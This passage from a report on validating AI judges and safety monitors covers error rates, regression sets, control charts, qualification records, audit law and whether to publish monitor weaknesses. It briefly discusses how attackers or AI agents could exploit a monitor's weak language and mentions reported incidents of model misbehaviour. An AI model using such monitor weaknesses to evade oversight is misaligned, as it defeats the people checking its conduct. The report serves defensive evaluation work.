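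The reference inputs serve the same purpose as EPRI's drill-bit check. Like a monitor's test sessions, they have to take the same route as real requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, 300 independently routed inputs have a 91% chance of including at least one affected request. With sticky routing, sending all 300 in one session might test only one server. Each input's known output also has to differ visibly from what a faulty server would produce.

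A fixed set of test cases is less reliable at catching processor defects because these often depend on the exact numbers in a calculation. Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs* (2026) reports a Stanford and Google study of more than 3,000 servers. The researchers added checks on individual instructions to existing test programs and found 39% more defective servers than the programs' own checks did. ByteDance replays the work that went wrong and compares the result with that from healthy hardware. An evaluation team could similarly rerun a random sample of its real cases on another machine.

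Using a second machine type would probably have helped in August 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the token corruption affected only its own TPU servers. The compiler bug also disappeared when engineers ran the same code on ordinary processors. Small numerical differences between machine types are normal, so the criterion compares the disagreement between types with the disagreement between two runs on one type.

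Anthropic recommends stating both the guaranteed resources and the limit at which the system stops a task, and setting them so that scores at the two differ only by noise. In its Terminal-Bench tests, a limit of three times the recommended amount achieved this. This advice is sensible for ranking models, where a limit prevents what Anthropic calls score inflation. A danger threshold needs a different rule because an attacker can rent a larger machine. If a model can carry out an attack only with ten times the memory, that capability is still real and the test should count it.

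Technical failures can add several percentage points of uncertainty to a benchmark score. OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure difficulties, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4%. Rerunning the missing problems is better than guessing their results, but the team has to define in advance what counts as a technical failure. For example, if an agent runs out of memory while installing packages, engineers may disagree about whether to blame the memory limit or the agent's choices.

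*GUARD*, which presents a system for managing large training clusters, observes that existing health checks mainly test whether a machine calculates correctly and often miss one that has become slow. In an evaluation with a time limit, a slow machine could turn a success into a failure, so the team should also record how long each run took.

### A threshold inside the noise

Capability scores feed into decisions under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a threshold can easily fall within the variation between runs. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of 500 hacking tasks, and the grading tests are sound. Five runs of the same model give these scores:

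| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 46.8% | 51.0% | 48.2% | 50.2% | 48.8% | 49.0% |

The 4.2-point spread is within the range Bjarnason and colleagues found. A developer who ran the test only once would add the safeguards if the result matched run 2 or 4, and leave them out if it matched any of the others.

The standard deviation is about 1.66 points, so the standard error of the mean is $1.66/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.74. With five runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 50.6%, which is 2.13 standard errors above the mean. The mean is below the threshold, but the developer can't rule out that the model's average score is above it, so a cautious rule would require the safeguards. If the mean and spread stayed the same, ten runs would bring the upper bound just below 50%. The developer should choose the number of runs in advance, as with the size of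 a labelled sample.

### What averaging removes

If the noise is random, one could argue, a team only has to average enough runs and can ignore where the noise comes from. This is right about random error, and averaging is the best remedy for much of the variation between agent runs. It doesn't work on bias, an error that is the same in every run. If each run has a constant bias $b$ and random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical error of the average of $n$ runs is

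$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose a tight memory limit lowered the score in all five runs above by 1.5 points, about the size of Anthropic's SWE-bench effect. With enough memory, the model's average score would be 50.5%, above the threshold. Increasing the number of runs from 5 to 100 would reduce the typical error only from 1.7 points to 1.5. If the mean stayed at 49.0%, the upper bound would fall to 49.3%, and the developer would be more confident in the wrong decision.

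The same fault can cause random or constant error, depending on how the team repeats the test. A defective GPU adds a little random error if each run uses a different machine, but it can bias the whole result if every run uses that GPU. If all the runs happen on a quiet Sunday night, they may have the same batch sizes and response times. Repeated runs measure only the variation that the team allows between them, so they should differ in day, server and machine. Crashes mostly lower a capability score, so averaging does not remove their effect.

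Averaging also works only for aggregate results, such as a count of harmful answers. A monitor that has to block a dangerous action can't rely on it, because the monitor gets only one attempt and a server fault may make that attempt fail.

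## The qualification record and the changes that require retesting

A judge that passed every test in August may not be the same tool in October, because an engineer has edited its prompt or the supplier has replaced the model. A qualification record helps people notice such changes. It lists what the tool may be used for, which version passed, the evidence for that result, and when that evidence is no longer valid.

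### A specimen record

This specimen describes a fictional judge that a developer uses before releasing a model:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Estimate the share of harmful answers to single questions in English about fraud, drugs and violence |
| Outside the role | Other languages, weapons, records of AI agents, live blocking |
| Tool and settings | Model K, version of June 12, 2026, run on the developer's own servers; temperature zero; serving software 4.2; verdict parser 1.4 |
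| Instructions and policy | Prompt 7 and harm policy 3.1, each with a code computed from its exact text |
| Reference labels | 1,240 answers from three models; three trained labellers per answer, working without the judge's verdicts; 40 disputed answers listed separately; no overlap with the answers used to write the prompt |
| Pass marks, set August 3 | 95% confidence that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are each below 5%; an unusable verdict counts as an error |
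| English results, August 10 | Missed 6 of 300 harmful answers (2.0%, upper bound 3.9%); flagged 15 of 600 harmless ones (2.5%, upper bound 3.8%). Pass |
| German results, August 10 | Missed 4 of 100 harmful answers (4.0%, upper bound 8.9%); flagged 6 of 200 harmless ones (3.0%, upper bound 5.8%). Fail |
| Known failures | Misses instructions hidden in fiction (4 of the 6 English misses); flags refusals that describe the danger |
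| Fallback | Two people label a random sample of 500 answers, and the release waits |
| Responsible person | The head of evaluations, by name, who can suspend the judge without asking anyone |
| Expiry | January 31, 2027, or earlier if a change requires a full retest |

The separate German row matters because, if the team had pooled the languages, it would have recorded 10 misses in 400 harmful answers, with an upper bound of 4.2%, and passed the judge for both. A sample of 100 harmful answers is too small to prove that the judge is worse in German. If the judge kept missing 4%, the team would need more than 1,000 harmful German answers to show that the miss rate was below 5%.

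The entry on reference labels should describe the labellers so that a reader can judge them too. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how well judges agree with people, reports that three experts rated each of its 1,994 samples and that the raters were professionals based in North America with a degree, relevant expertise and native-level English. A reader can infer that these labels are poor evidence about answers in Hindi. The record should also keep all three ratings of each answer. Evaluators usually merge them into one "gold" label, but Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, warn that merging can mislead when the criteria allow more than one reasonable rating.

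How the team arrived at the prompt also matters. RAND, a research institute, compared several ways of building automatic graders. A single scoring guide worked best, while automatic prompt optimisation often fitted the prompt too closely to artificial validation data. If the specimen's team had refined its prompt on the same 1,240 answers, the 2% miss rate would probably be an underestimate. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, similarly advises evaluators to adjust prompts for the tested model on one set of items and report results on another.

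### Full retests and regression sets

A full retest compares the tool's output with the reference labels again and checks the results against the pass marks. A regression set is a smaller, fixed set of cases that a team reruns to check whether the tool still behaves as it did before. Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases, which is few enough to run after every change.

How much work a full retest takes depends on what has changed. If only the judge has changed, the old labels are still correct and the retest takes little more than computing time. A new policy makes some of those labels wrong, so experts have to review them. A new language or a very different model under test requires new answers as well as new labels.

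| Change | What to run | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new version of the judge's model | Full retest on the existing labels | A new model makes a new judge |
| New instructions | Full retest on the existing labels | A small change in wording can have a large effect |
| New harm policy | Full retest after experts review the labels | Some answers have moved from harmless to harmful, or the reverse |
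| New tested model, similar to earlier ones | Regression set, plus human labels for a sample of the new model's answers | The judge is the same but the answers may not be |
| New language | Full retest in that language | Results in one language don't carry over to another |
| Much more capable tested system | Full retest on new answers, including attempts to mislead the judge | The system may write harmful answers that are harder to recognise |
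| Incident or serious miss | Suspension, then a full retest with similar cases added | The record has turned out to be wrong or incomplete |
| New server, processor or serving software, with the same model and prompt | Regression set | The change shouldn't affect verdicts, and the set tests whether it did |

A team that keeps rewriting its prompt and retesting on the same labels will eventually pass by luck, so it needs newly labeled examples from time to time.

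If a software change alters 1% of a judge's verdicts, a regression set of 200 randomly chosen cases has an 87% chance of including at least one altered verdict, while a set of 50 has a 39% chance. Some verdicts may also vary from run to run when nothing has changed, so the team can run the unchanged judge on the set 20 times and note the largest number of verdicts that differ from those on record. If the judge still behaves the same way after the change, the first run after it has at most a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding that number. A higher number should trigger a full retest.

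A monitor's regression set can contain past incidents, like those OpenAI recreated for its long-running model. The team should add new incidents but never remove old ones just because the monitor now catches them, since a later version may miss them again.

Suppliers sometimes change a tool without announcing it, as with Perspective API. Running the regression set before and after every evaluation is the best protection, because it doesn't depend on the supplier giving notice.

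### Spot checks and control charts

A regression set contains only old answers, so people also need to label a random sample of recent ones without seeing the judge's verdicts. They will disagree with the judge on some answers, and a control chart helps them decide when the disagreements are too many to blame on chance.

The chart plots the share of disagreements each week. It has a centre line at the usual share, $\bar p$, and an upper limit that is conventionally three standard deviations higher:

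$$\bar p + 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers that people read each week. When a point lies above the limit, somebody looks for the cause.

Suppose 10% of the answers given to the specimen judge are harmful. At its measured error rates, it should disagree with people on $0.1 \times 2\% + 0.9 \times 2.5\%$, or 2.45%, of all answers. If people read 200 answers a week, they should find about five disagreements. The limit is 11.5, so 12 disagreements would start an investigation.

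Now suppose the miss rate rises tenfold, from 2% to 20%. The share of disagreements rises only to 4.25% (eight or nine a week), because few of the answers are harmful. The chart would signal a problem in only about one week in seven. A team that relied on this chart could easily use a badly damaged judge for a month.

A separate chart for misses is much more sensitive. If the team mixes 100 known harmful answers into each week's work, the judge should normally miss about two, and the chart's upper limit is just over six. At a miss rate of 20%, the number of misses would almost certainly exceed that limit in the first week. The team still needs the weekly sample of recent answers, because the planted answers reveal only changes in the judge.

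Charting the number of answers the judge flags requires no human labels, but that number also changes whenever the tested models do. A rise could mean that a model has become more dangerous or that the judge now flags answers more readily.

### What developers disclose

System cards contain parts of a qualification record. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, has a change log and a warning that graders change over time. But unless each score comes with the grader's version and error rates, a reader comparing two cards can't tell whether a model has improved or its grader has changed.

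Developers disclose uneven amounts of information about their monitors. OpenAI gave no error rates in its August post on its expanded monitoring system. It did acknowledge a weakness in monitoring reasoning in its safety overview for Astra, which a qualification record should list under known failures. Anthropic's results for three incidents are more useful than a general assurance, but they can't show how often a monitor raises false alarms during ordinary work.

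OpenAI has also begun publishing reports on individual cases of misbehaviour by its models, starting with six in September. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI cautions that the cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Others can use the cases to build their own regression sets, but nobody can calculate a miss rate from them.

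Some research papers already do better. *MUSE* identifies its judge's exact prompt, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* gives the counts behind its error rates. A developer could add both to a system card in a few lines.

### How far rules and guidelines reach

NAAIMES gives the clearest advice on judges, though following it is voluntary. It recommends checking a judge against human labels on a representative sample, and doing the same for language models that search transcripts for cheating. It also recommends keeping the judge's logs and a record of the model version, supplier, settings and exact version of the code. It sets no pass mark. Its formal scope excludes adversarial tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses. The judge in the opening example, which counts harmful answers to dangerous requests, may therefore fall outside that scope, though the advice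 still suits it well.

The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and refers readers to it for more detail on scoring. NIST released the draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results, so it applies to the tools as well as the model.

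The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to the tools by implication. According to NAAIMES, the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result holds under the test's own conditions and isn't an artefact of the method. A low count of harmful answers fails that requirement if it is low only because the judge missed many of them. A hosted judge that changes without notice undermines reproducibility. But a developer could try to meet these general requirements without separately qualifying its judge.

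*Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI complies with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI. The company commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Recording those conditions is the same idea as an expiry entry. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and may run lighter tests after a model update or when a model's risk may have changed materially.

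OpenAI's framework gives further training, riskier uses and serious incidents as examples of reasons to update a report, all of which concern the model. A faulty grader could count under the general rule, which applies when OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The framework lists classifiers among OpenAI's monitoring tools and commits the company to assessing its safeguards, but it sets no error limit for monitors or graders. It also lets OpenAI skip an update for a model it considers similarly safe or safer, and that assessment may depend on the graders.

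OpenAI's later documents deal with the tools more directly. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include adversarial tests of sandboxes and of every service the model could touch, which would have covered the package server. They also recommend live monitoring with high recall (a low miss rate), but a team would have to define "high" as a number before it could test a monitor against it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to a judge used in a later release test.

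By November, OpenAI had extended the idea to deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates models and safeguards at each stage, from research to public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a given model's reasoning and actions. A change in the tested model is therefore a reason to recheck the monitor, as in the table above.

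#### Illinois SB 315

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

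DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that these audits test companies against their own standards, because the developers write the frameworks. If a developer promises that every judge in a release test has a miss rate below 5%, the auditor can ask for the evidence, but a promise of "robust evaluations" leaves much less to check. Skadden adds that the audit includes an assessment of internal controls for compliance, which might cover who may change a grader's prompt.

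The law therefore gives developers a mixed incentive. A precise promise about a judge makes the audit more valuable, but the auditor can also find that the company broke it, so a cautious legal department may prefer a vague promise. New York passed a similar audit requirement and then dropped it during negotiations.

More specific standards may follow. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work with developers that could inform formal standards, though AISI does not seek to impose requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

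#### The risk of paperwork

More documentation doesn't necessarily mean more safety. Feakins and colleagues, who favour safety cases, warn against "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision already made. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He therefore expects safety cases to rest on unprincipled judgements and, under commercial pressure, to become a stamp of approval.

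His objection is weaker against a record for a single tool. The claim that a judge misses fewer than 5% of a certain kind of answer is narrow, and an outsider with the same judge and labels can repeat the test. But the objection applies again when the developer uses that record in a larger argument that the model is safe, because the rest of the argument could still be unsound even if the judge was measured well.

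Tool records can also create paper safety. A team could renew the expiry date every six months without running any tests, or lower a pass mark after a failure. An auditor could look for this by comparing test dates with renewal dates and asking how many tools have failed. If a developer's tools have never failed a test, the tools may be excellent, or the pass marks may be too low.

### Tracing the runs that a fault affected

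Suppose that in December the developer discovers that version 1.4 of the specimen's verdict parser has been counting unusable verdicts as harmless. The developer needs to know which runs used that version and which releases depended on those runs. The specimen describes the judge but doesn't list the runs, so each run needs its own record.

A columnist in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes that every evaluation leave such a "receipt". It would record the date, the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, and the configuration of the model and its safeguards. It would also state whether customers shared the system and identify the stored evidence. The columnist also wants testing contracts to include two related clauses. One would require the evaluator to notify every customer whose runs used a materially faulty configuration,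 even if the fault came to light in another customer's test. The other would let customers ask the evaluator to check their past runs against that configuration.

The incidents of 2026 support the proposal. Anthropic had to review 141,006 runs after the fact and still missed the transcripts that contained a fourth incident. With a receipt for each run, it could have listed every run in an affected environment before reading any transcripts.

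A receipt copied from the intended settings of Irregular's environments would have wrongly recorded that they had no internet connection. The columnist rightly asks for the network policy in force, which the evaluator can establish only by testing it, so the receipt should include the log of the connection test.

When a model is used as a judge, the qualification record has to identify the model, prompt, policy and parser. The developer also has to keep the tested model's answers and the judge's full output, so that it can correct an error in the parser and recount earlier results without running either model again. If the developer kept only the totals, it would have to repeat the tests, and the supplier might have withdrawn the judge's model by then.

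Stored records also need protection. OpenAI's September guidelines suggest write-once storage for agents' transcripts, which would help investigators and prevent accidental edits. Full transcripts may contain dangerous instructions or private data, so a developer may have to restrict access to them or delete some early. The receipts contain little besides dates, settings and version numbers, so the developer can keep them much longer.

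### Whether to publish error rates

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep parts of the qualification record secret. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful requests overall but 40% in one language. The overall rate is little help to someone trying to evade the monitor, because it doesn't reveal which requests will get through. But if they know the rate for that language, they can switch to it and become eight times as likely to escape detection. AI agents may also learn about a monitor's weak points if descriptions of those weak points end up in training data.

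The danger is much smaller for a judge used in a release test. That judge doesn't check the released model's answers, so knowing that it misses 2% of harmful answers doesn't help people who misuse the model. The case for withholding the judge's exact prompt and labelled answers is stronger, because a model trained on them might learn to write harmful answers that the judge passes.

Keeping the error rates secret also prevents outsiders from correcting a published count of harmful answers and lets a developer conceal that a monitor works badly. An attacker may still find the language in which the monitor is weak by trying several, but each failed attempt risks detection, so secrecy does slow the attacker somewhat.

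It seems reasonable for developers to publish overall miss rates and false-alarm rates for both judges and monitors, along with sample sizes and the unit counted (such as an action or a session). They could also publish subgroup results for judges. For monitors, they could show subgroup results to an auditor immediately and publish them after fixing any weaknesses they reveal, much as software companies handle security flaws. The argument for secrecy is weakest when the monitor is a guard model that anyone can download, since an attacker can measure its miss rate in every language on their own copy without setting off an alarm.
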